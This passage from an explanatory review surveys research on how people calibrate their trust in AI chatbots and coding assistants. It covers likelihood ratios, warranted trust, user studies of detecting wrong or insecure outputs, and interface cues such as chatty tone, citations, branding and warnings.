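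*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two kinds of case by dividing the rate of reliance on right advice by the rate of reliance on wrong advice. The result is a likelihood ratio, which for Ruth is 75/60, or 1.25. On questions where only Ruth or only the chatbot was right at first, her following the advice is weak evidence that it was right.

These measures suit laboratory studies better than everyday use because they require the user to have an initial answer to keep or abandon. Ruth usually asks the chatbot because she doesn't have one. RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where she and the chatbot make the same mistake, and those mistakes are probably among the hardest for her to notice.

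### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

A questionnaire records an attitude, as far as people can report it, while behaviour shows reliance. Lee and See explain that the two can differ because beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Operators who trust a controller may have no time to engage it, or may think it more trouble than it is worth.

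*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.425) between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. People with higher scores also made more use of the AI's explanations and less use of the underlying evidence, which could have shown them that the AI was wrong.

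Questionnaires about people's general attitudes can mislead in the other direction. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

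Many studies also ask for a single rating of the whole system, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that calibration is a relation between trust and performance. A single rating can show at most the average gap between the two. To find out whether Ruth's trust has any resolution, researchers would have to ask her how much she trusts individual answers and then check whether those answers are correct.

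But behaviour can be misleading too. If Ruth had already decided to move the evening tablet to the morning, her agreement with the chatbot doesn't show that she relied on it. And people who accept everything from a very accurate system will make good decisions without judging anything. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, don't count this as appropriate reliance. They reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is, so studies that use the phrase may have measured different things.

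### Calibration without verification, and verification without calibration

All these measures describe how a person relates to a system, whereas verified reliability rests on evidence about the system itself and need not involve users' opinions. For example, a laboratory could establish how often a chatbot answers drug questions correctly before the public has used it.

A user's trust can be well calibrated even when the system is dangerous. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 percent of dosage questions correctly, and a pharmacist who has often caught its mistakes expects it to be right 40 percent of the time. Her calibrated trust protects her because she looks up every answer, but it doesn't protect customers who ask the same chatbot and believe it.

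People can also be calibrated by luck. If a user guesses that an untested chatbot is right 93 percent of the time, and it is, his trust is perfectly calibrated, but nobody has grounds for saying so. A user can also be badly calibrated about a chatbot whose reliability has been verified. Suppose careful tests show that a chatbot is right 97 percent of the time, but a man who has read an alarming news story thinks it is right only 50 percent of the time. His mistake doesn't make the test results any less valid.

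Measuring calibration requires comparing users' trust with a measure of the system's reliability that doesn't come from their own opinions. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) made this a condition for inclusion in their survey of 96 publications, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust may be good or bad depending on what the system can do. A company therefore can't offer its users' well-calibrated trust as a substitute for testing. To know that their trust is calibrated, it must already have measured the system's reliability, and that measurement would be much better evidence about safety than the users' trust.

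A reliability figure must also fit the task. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot interface that estimates a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and responds when they differ. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The system's trustworthiness started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general benchmark for language models. The participants' starting trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.658. The software therefore classified all 15 as undertrusting before they had asked anything. Its standard message for undertrusting users included "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." Nobody had established that 0.925 was accurate for those tasks, and the participants' caution may have been sensible.

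Even an accurate figure for average reliability gives little information about catastrophic failure. If a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, a user who trusts it at 90 percent is perfectly calibrated, whether its mistakes are wrong film dates or lethal doses. If one answer in 10,000 is lethal, correcting it raises accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and hardly anyone can state their trust that precisely. For legal tasks, Ding and colleagues' software counted gaps of up to 0.06 as good calibration. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, that is 600 times the change from correcting the lethal answers.

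Verified reliability has the same weakness if testers report only an average. But testers can search for lethal answers and count them separately. Measuring whether users' trust is calibrated to severe failures would require those counts too, along with users' estimates of how likely such failures are.

### Warranted trust

The user who guessed 93 percent seems to have got something wrong even though his number was right. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call what he lacks *warranted* trust. They hold that to trust an AI system is to believe that it will keep to some contract, such as giving correct answers, while accepting that one could be harmed if it doesn't. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) specifies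 that the trust must result from the system's ability to keep the contract "rather than being coincidental".

Some researchers use "warranted trust" more loosely. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) equates it with trust that matches trustworthiness. The lucky guess would qualify under that definition but not under the causal one, because the user would have guessed 93 percent whatever the chatbot was like.

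On the causal reading, we can test whether trust is warranted by making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. If Ruth's recipes began to fail, she would trust the chatbot's recipes less, so her trust in them is probably warranted, even though no laboratory has tested them. If the chatbot's advice about drug interactions became worse, she would probably not notice and would keep trusting it, so that trust is probably unwarranted. Any part of her trust that comes from the kindly tone is unwarranted for the same reason, even if the chatbot is excellent. This test is close to asking for the likelihood ratio of her feeling, since both depend on whether she would feel differently about a worse system.

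Warranted trust can still be at the wrong level. Ruth's trust in the recipes might rise and fall with their quality but always be ten points too high. Researchers need to find out both what her trust responds to and how high it is.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trusting a model to be correct means more than believing in its average accuracy. They imagine a model that makes yes-or-no decisions and is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation reveals that the model is right more often for some groups of people than for others, a user can reasonably trust it in some cases, even though its average accuracy hasn't changed. In the extreme case, a model that was always right about one half of the cases and always wrong about the other would be very useful to anyone who knew which half was which. On this account, users need access to the patterns that separate right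 outputs from wrong ones, and Ruth's flat 90 percent shows that she lacks it.

### Is calibration the right goal?

Recent critics object both to how researchers measure calibration and to its place as the aim of the field. Ding and colleagues base the measurement objection on experience with their own software. Observers set the system's score by judging events before participants saw each answer. The participants' score came one step later, from their ratings and whether they accepted the answer. Ding and colleagues conclude that a gap between two such scores may reflect incompatible measurements as much as misplaced trust.

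Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for the legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, but the software signalled a mismatch least often there, at 64 percent of steps compared with 82 percent for the financial tasks. The gaps were smaller in the legal sessions, so a gap of a given size did not mean the same thing in every setting. The study had 15 participants, and observers supplied the system's scores by hand, so it shows a problem with one design rather than with users in general. Ding and colleagues recommend recording the evidence behind each number and using some tasks where the quality of the options is independently known.

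Trust and reliability are much easier to compare when both are measured in the same unit. Researchers can ask Ruth how many of the next 100 answers will be right, then count how many are. Sensitivity, RAIR and RSR avoid the problem of units because they need only a record of which advice was right and whether the person followed it. These methods work for correctness, but a score of 5 out of 7 for "I feel safe with this chatbot" has no obvious counterpart among test results, and we would learn very little by subtracting one from the other.

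A second objection is that better calibration may not lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. It also describes an experiment in which people made more accurate final decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it really was. The exaggeration may have made up for people's tendency to discount good advice. But exaggerating confidence would be risky in answers about medicines, because it would also make wrong answers more persuasive.

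Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the broadest criticism. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It recommends the left one because it is shorter, which is true. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the length and the hiker trusted it, but measuring that trust would not reveal that waiting or turning back might have been wiser.

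According to Benk and Sokol, trust calibration assumes that someone can tell which outputs are correct, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that everyone already knows the goals and options. These assumptions hold for what decision theorists call small-world problems but fail for large-world problems, in which people may not know all the possible outcomes or even what they want. The AI may also change a user's preferences during the conversation, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

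Defenders of calibration could answer that it needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024) define good reliance by comparison with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome and updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Hullman and colleagues (2025) found that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often leave the decision problem underspecified, and suggest treating studies without a well-defined decision problem as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has defined the problem, which is the difficult part in large-world cases. They accept that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems and do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

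How much their criticism matters to Ruth depends on what she asks. If she asks whether her husband should move into a care home, no answer key exists, so nobody can measure her calibration or verify the chatbot's reliability on that question. But whether two drugs are dangerous together does not depend on Ruth's goals or how she frames the decision, and a laboratory can check what the chatbot tells people about them.

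## How well can users tell when an AI is wrong or insecure?

Researchers can test whether people are less comfortable with wrong answers than right ones by asking them to judge each answer in a mix of both. In two such experiments, people did only slightly better than chance. Studies of programmers have found that many feel confident about code that an attacker could exploit.

### Rating a chatbot's answers

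Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, together with a language model's answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, usually after reading the model's explanation. They could not see the model's own confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer.

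The *calibration gap* is the difference between how closely people's estimates matched the model's accuracy and how closely the model's own confidence did. The researchers grouped similar estimates and compared each group's average with the share of answers that were right. For GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated its accuracy. The models' own confidence was much closer to their actual accuracy.

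The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and models distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which the last section called resolution. It is measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer is rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60 percent, while the models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 percent. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

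In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. People gave lower estimates when the text began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates to long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than to bare statements of about nine words. The extra words did not help them judge, as they preferred the right answer 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with bare statements. The statistical test moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

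People respond to stated uncertainty, so it can help them when it matches the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the ratings where the two matched. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions still did not improve, because people who rightly doubted the model's answer seldom knew a better one.

The size of the calibration gap in this study can't be carried over to today's chatbots. The models tested are now old, and newer ones get far more of the questions right. The researchers also picked questions across a range of model confidence, so the models were wrong on 37 to 50 percent of them. Someone who expected 85 percent of answers to be right would have been badly overconfident in this study, but might be about right with a current model without being any better at judging answers. The discrimination result depends less on average accuracy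 because it compares right answers with wrong ones, but newer models' mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

### What a verdict of "correct" is worth

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studies how people judge answers they can't work out themselves. Participants had finished high school, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a fixed fee.

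Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

In the results, *precision* is the share of answers judged correct that really were correct. *Recall* is the share of right answers that people judged correct, and *accuracy* is the share of all judgements that were right. From the precision we can work out the likelihood ratio of a "correct" verdict, which is how often people give it to right answers divided by how often they give it to wrong ones. Because half the answers were right, the formula is simple:

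likelihood ratio = precision ÷ (1 − precision)

| What people saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 1.14 |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 1.24 |
| Answer and argument for it | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 1.28 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 1.38 |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 1.44 |

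The paper's tables disagree by a point or so, so the second decimal place of these ratios means little, but all the ratios are low. Suppose Ruth's chatbot is right 90 percent of the time and she judges its answers as well as these participants did. If she sees only an answer and thinks it is correct, the chance that it is correct rises from 90 to 91 percent. If she also sees arguments on both sides and still thinks it is correct, the chance rises to 93 percent.

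Ruth's doubts would be slightly stronger evidence. From the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted, we can calculate that those who saw the answer alone rejected wrong answers about 1.2 times as often as right ones. The ratio was about 1.6 for people who saw arguments on both sides and 1.8 for those who saw a reasoning trace. If Ruth read the trace and rejected the answer, the chance of an error would rise from 10 to about 17 percent.

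Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided arguments persuaded people whether the answers were right or wrong. People who saw a trace were exactly as accurate as people who saw both sides. Traces made people accept more right answers (75 percent, compared with 60 percent for people who saw only the answer) without making them accept more wrong ones (54 percent in both groups). People who saw a summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

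In signal detection terms, the two leading groups had nearly the same sensitivity (0.57 for the trace group and 0.54 for the two-sided group), but the trace group was more inclined to say "correct". The two-sided group accepted only 47 percent of the wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Ruth might well accept that tradeoff for questions about medicines, where following a wrong answer could be much worse than ignoring a right one.

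But the samples are too small for firm conclusions. Each group made about 200 judgements, so a difference in accuracy between two groups has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The best groups were 6.6 points more accurate than the answer-only group, which could be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

The difference was bigger between people who said they knew the solution to a problem and people who didn't. In the answer-only group, those who knew it judged 80 percent of answers correctly, and those who couldn't solve the problem judged 47 percent, slightly worse than a coin flip. These figures come from even fewer judgements, but they make sense, since someone who knows the solution can compare it with the AI's answer. Confidence about a whole subject seems less useful. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, people who rated their own knowledge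 of a topic highly were not detectably better at judging the model's answers about it.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged 87 percent of answers correct, and their judgments were right 56 percent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 36 percent correct, and their judgments were right 67 percent of the time. Unhelpful traces tended to accompany wrong answers, so finding a trace unhelpful was a much better guide to whether the answer was correct than finding it helpful.

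### Insecure code that seems secure

An insecure program may do everything its author wants until somebody attacks it, so its flaws can be harder to notice than an error in a written answer to a physics problem.

An early experiment suggested that AI could lead programmers to write less secure code while feeling more confident in its security. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, most of them students. Thirty-three could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without AI. On four of the five tasks analysed, the group with AI produced less secure solutions. In a task about adding names to a database, for example, 36 percent of them wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7 percent of the others. Yet on every task the AI group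 rated its answers as more secure on average. Within that group, people with insecure solutions trusted the AI more than those with secure solutions did.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Codex is long out of date, and the control group was small. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the overall effect of AI on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

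In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account with the owner's permission. The researchers told everyone they would assess the code for security as well as function.

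Nobody produced a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, none of the programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, which can let an attacker impersonate the server. Yet most developers agreed afterward with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The published percentages work out to 31 of the 44 developers, both for the tasks they did with Copilot and for those they did without it.

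The overconfidence was just as common without AI, so we can't blame it on the assistant. Fewer developers said their code was insecure when they had used Copilot (3 compared with 8), but the effect was not statistically significant. People who blame AI for a false sense of security need to compare programmers who use it with those who don't, because both groups may be equally overconfident.

The study had no secure solutions for comparison, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for a developer's confidence. But if 70 percent of developers feel confident about insecure code, the ratio can't exceed 100/70, or about 1.4, even if every developer with secure code feels confident. The reviewers' standard was strict, however. They failed any solution that contained a misuse from a published list, and some developers who agreed with the statement may have meant that their code was secure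 enough.

### Knowing about security and asking for it

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their instructions to Copilot, and five more mentioned it in words copied from the task description. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to best practice. For the connection task, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol and 42 percent of the missing name checks. It did not mention three of the faults in the Gmail task. The developers could therefore have obtained somewhat safer code by asking for a review, but the review would have left serious faults in place and might have reassured them.

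Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here too, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompts, even though they had just been discussing it. Two later found problems that the task description hadn't pointed out. One noticed that any user could edit another user's profile, and the other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained.

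Most of these developers rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and one observed that "code can look correct but still be insecure". On a questionnaire alone, they would have seemed suitably cautious. The sample was small, however, and because the tasks did not ask for security, some developers may have left it out knowing they were only taking part in a study. One said that he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job.

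### How developers misjudged their speed

Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent; METR, 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them faster. In a report on a later survey, METR (2026) says they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by an average of 40 percentage points.

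The trial measured speed, so it isn't evidence about whether the tools were safe. But it does show that developers with plenty of experience of their own work could still get the direction of the effect wrong. They could see how long a task took with AI, but not how long the same task would have taken without it. Ruth thinks the chatbot has kept her husband safe, but she similarly can't see how he would have fared without its advice.

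The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. This also happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

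In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working unaided.

Developers who now say AI speeds them up may therefore be right, but their estimates remain a poor measure of how much. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its employees knew about the earlier overestimates and corrected for them. If so, people can assess themselves more accurately by learning how wrong others have been. Another possible explanation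 is that METR's employees do different work.

### What people question in real conversations

In experiments, people have to judge every answer, whereas Ruth has to decide which ones to question. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In each exchange, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7 percent of the exchanges, and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

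The answers gave users little to check. About 32 percent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. Correcting for false detections by the software that identified these appeals would lower the first figure to about 21 percent, which is still far higher than the share with a web address.

Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 70 percent of the answers. This group included 14 percent of conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 12 percent of those seeking information and 5 percent of those about writing. This may be because people who try a technical fix soon find out if it hasn't worked.

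These records can't show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong, because the researchers did not assess which ones were. They also leave out anything users looked up elsewhere. Another language model sorted the users' replies into categories, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases it labelled as checking or challenging. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the answer comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

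### Which tasks give users useful feedback?

Kahneman and Klein's requirement of rapid, unequivocal feedback helps explain why the same person can judge one property of an AI's work and miss another. Developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study could run their programs to see whether they worked. On the harder task, 91 percent of those with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45 percent of those without it. The developers got no comparable feedback on the screen when a program was insecure.

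Feedback about one property of an AI's output can even make users confident about another. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study took code from the AI, fixed an error that stopped it from running, wrote tests and submitted the code after it passed them. The code was insecure, but the tests checked only whether it worked.

Users can judge an AI's work well when they soon see its mistakes and can tell what caused them. Ruth can check the chatbot's arithmetic by adding up the figures herself, and she can read a letter it has rewritten for her. If it translates the letter into Portuguese, which she can't read, she may learn of a mistake only from a puzzled reply, which may never come. Gardening advice is in between. She will see whether her roses die, but only after months, and she may blame the frost rather than the advice.

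People with the right knowledge can often find faults that users miss. Mousavi and colleagues tried an automated checker on the connection task, but it missed the relevant faults, and no tool existed for the faults in the Gmail task. So two researchers, each with four years of security experience, read every solution separately. They almost always agreed about what was wrong with code that most of the people who wrote it had considered secure.

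## How do interface design and default settings change trust?

Ruth has never seen test results for her chatbot or read its privacy policy. She has seen its screen, which has a friendly greeting, a company logo, tidy paragraphs, an occasional link and a line of grey text saying it can make mistakes. Designers chose all of this, and they could use most of it for a much worse chatbot. They also chose the default settings, which Ruth has never looked at.

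### From cues to trust

A *cue* is anything a user can perceive and take as a sign of trustworthiness. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) describe how people use cues. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model adapts psychologists' accounts of how people judge each other's personalities. People can't see extraversion, but they will probably infer it when they meet a talkative man in colourful clothes. Users likewise can't see whether a system is trustworthy and have to infer it from cues.

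According to the model, the accuracy of the inference depends on four conditions. Suppose that a laboratory has tested Ruth's chatbot on drug interactions.

- *Relevance* is how strongly the cue goes with the property it is supposed to indicate. The test result is highly relevant to whether Ruth should trust the chatbot about tablets. The popularity of the brand is much less so.
- *Availability* is whether the user can get at the cue. If the laboratory keeps its results private, they can't help Ruth.
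- *Detection* is whether the user notices it. The company might publish the results behind a faint link that Ruth never sees, or she might be in a hurry.
- *Utilisation* is whether the user interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight. Ruth might read "97 percent" as "practically always", although it means three wrong answers in every hundred.

Ruth can pay close attention and still misjudge the chatbot if she sees only irrelevant cues. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human-likeness, which strongly influences how trustworthy people think a system is, even though designers can make any system seem human, whatever it can do. A cue that good and bad systems display equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' theorem, so seeing it is no reason to trust a system more or less.

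In the model, trustworthiness also depends on what a person needs. Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer is right 95 percent of the time on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, and a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both want at least 90 percent. The program meets that standard only for the light-skinned patient, who could sincerely recommend it to the other even though it isn't accurate enough for them.

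Schlicker and colleagues call recommendations, certificates and labels *secondary cues*, because they come from someone else's assessment of the system. Most people need such cues because they lack the expertise to evaluate technical documents. But secondary cues can omit important information. For example, a developer may tell a certifier about a system's accuracy but leave out other measures of its errors. Some secondary cues are fraudulent, like the data in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. If Ruth's neighbour recommends the chatbot because it is good at recipes, Ruth gains no new evidence about its reliability on medicines.

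The paper presents a theory but doesn't test it. Its four conditions are still useful for working out why a design changed people's trust and whether the change made their trust more accurate.

### Why a cheap cue loses its value

Liao and Sundar's MATCH model, in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), separates a system's real properties from the cues that communicate them and from the rules of thumb (heuristics) users apply to interpret those cues. People rely on heuristics when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine a system carefully. One heuristic is that a system that explains itself must be capable.

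Liao and Sundar call a cue *warranted* if it meets three conditions. The company must use it truthfully, it must reflect a real property of the AI, and it must lead the intended users to trust that property about as much as they should. An honest, accurate explanation can therefore fail the third condition. If users never read it and feel reassured merely because it exists, their trust doesn't depend on what it says.

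Users can rarely check whether a company is being truthful, so Liao and Sundar also recommend *expensive* cues. They borrow the idea from theories of signalling in evolution. According to these theories, a signal stays reliable if sending it is too demanding for those who lack the quality it indicates.

A safety badge can lose its value as evidence if it is easy to copy. Suppose that 80 percent of safe medical chatbots and 20 percent of unsafe ones display a "clinically tested" badge. The badge has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a 50 percent probability of safety to 80 percent. But if the badge is only a picture, the makers of unsafe chatbots can copy it. Once 60 percent of unsafe chatbots display it, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the badge raises the probability only to 57 percent. If 80 percent display it, the badge is no longer evidence of safety, though people who learned to trust it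 earlier may continue to do so.

Liao and Sundar define expense as any investment a company must make to present a cue believably, which seems too broad. By that definition, a polished visual explanation is more expensive than an accuracy figure, but a rich company can pay for one as easily with a poor model as with a good one. To distinguish good systems from bad ones, a cue has to cost more for the worse system. A strict independent audit meets this requirement, since a bad system will probably fail it. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that small companies may be unable to afford expensive cues even when their products are good.

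### Conversational form

A chatty manner is among the easiest cues to add to an interface. In a 2026 experiment, *Chat but Verify*, Maggie Liao and Sundar had 477 people try either a highly conversational or a less conversational version of an AI health assistant that gave them misinformation.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which participants believed they were helping to test a new product. Each submitted one question from a prepared set. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got the conversational version found the misinformation more credible.

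Liao and Sundar trace the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Conversation made people less likely to think of the assistant this way. That may be a reasonable response to a machine that can hold a conversation, but the ability to converse isn't evidence about whether ginger cures cancer.

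Every participant received misinformation, so the experiment doesn't show how a conversational manner affects belief in true answers or people's ability to tell true answers from false ones.

The experiment also tested a verification button that let people see whether evidence supported the answer. One group had to click it before continuing, and another could click it or ignore it. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and a fourth had neither. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked the button. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone didn't lower it. People who choose to check may be more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory button is the better test of how checking affects trust.

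### Citations and explanations

Many chatbots search for documents and then write an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They can also show users the documents or explain how the answer relates to them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested whether this information helps people choose the better of two answers.

They recruited 21 crowd workers and used 30 questions. For each question, participants saw two answers, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They then judged the same two answers again with explanations added. Depending on the question, the explanations listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source or pointed out what an answer had left out. All the explanations were truthful, and when the program had written an answer without consulting any document, the explanation stated that the answer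 had no traceable origin.

Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons (28 percent) without explanations and in 165 (55 percent) with them. In 69 comparisons, participants switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links between statements and sources accounted for 27 of these switches, lists of passages for 23, and notes about coverage for 19.

This is a large improvement, but the 300 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Six people completed every set of questions, so 180 of the judgements came from them. Participants also judged the same pair of answers twice in a row, the second time with a label criticising one of them, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted them to choose.

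Another problem is that, in the tests of citations, the answer counted as worse was one that the model had written from memory, without sources. Someone who always preferred the answer with citations would have scored well without judging whether either answer was true. One participant said that an answer's "quoted sources look authoritative", a comment someone could make with or without reading carefully.

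The distinction matters because AI answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations, according to earlier research cited by Łajewska and Balog. Links are easy to produce, and an irrelevant one looks the same as a good one until somebody opens it. If Ruth sees a link to a medical journal and doesn't open it, it reassures her equally whether the article supports the advice, contradicts it or is unrelated. Opening the link gives her a much stronger cue about whether to trust the advice.

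Participants also trusted answers for being clear, practical or full of examples, even when other answers were better. They tended to dismiss citations on matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

### The host's name

Organisations often put their own name on a chatbot that runs on another company's model. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 526 students and employees at a German university that had done this. The chatbot displayed the university's logo and colours, but its default model was GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time.

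The main comparison used the 116 people who regularly used both products. They rated each on five-point scales.

| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Made-up answers that users noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Caution about made-up answers | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Wrong answers in a test of 50 questions | 25 | 19 |

Users thought the university's chatbot made things up less often than ChatGPT, but it gave six more wrong answers when Hannig and colleagues tested both. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the university's chatbot was worse. In another test, on recognising errors in 10,000 examples, it did slightly better than ChatGPT (71.9 percent compared with 70.1). Neither test gives much support to users' impression that the university's chatbot was clearly better.

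Their lower privacy concerns had a better basis. The university excluded conversations from AI training and kept data processing within the European Union. Its logo was a relevant cue about who handled the data, but a poor one about accuracy.

The survey can't show how much of the difference in trust came from the logo. People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study but used ChatGPT for private purposes too. The university also provided training and supporting material. When the researchers compared people who used only one of the products, the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant, but the differences in privacy concerns and noticed errors remained. To isolate the logo's effect, researchers would have to give people the same chatbot with and without the logo.

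### Warnings

ChatGPT displayed a permanent warning below the text box that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. The university's chatbot showed such a warning only on its login page, yet people reported being about equally careful with both. The questionnaire on caution had low internal consistency, meaning its items didn't measure a single attitude well, so the study could have missed a real difference. The study also relied on what people said about their checking and didn't observe it.

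Hannig and colleagues also cite research that is more favourable to warnings. In one experiment, a persistent disclaimer improved people's reliance on AI in a complex problem-solving task more than the other methods tested. Another found that warnings helped people detect made-up content without making them much more doubtful of genuine content. These results seem to conflict with the failure of the warning icon in *Chat but Verify*, though the tasks and warnings differed.

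A warning that appears under every answer looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so Ruth can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. It can make her trust all of them a little less or prompt her to look something up, but only what she finds can help her tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

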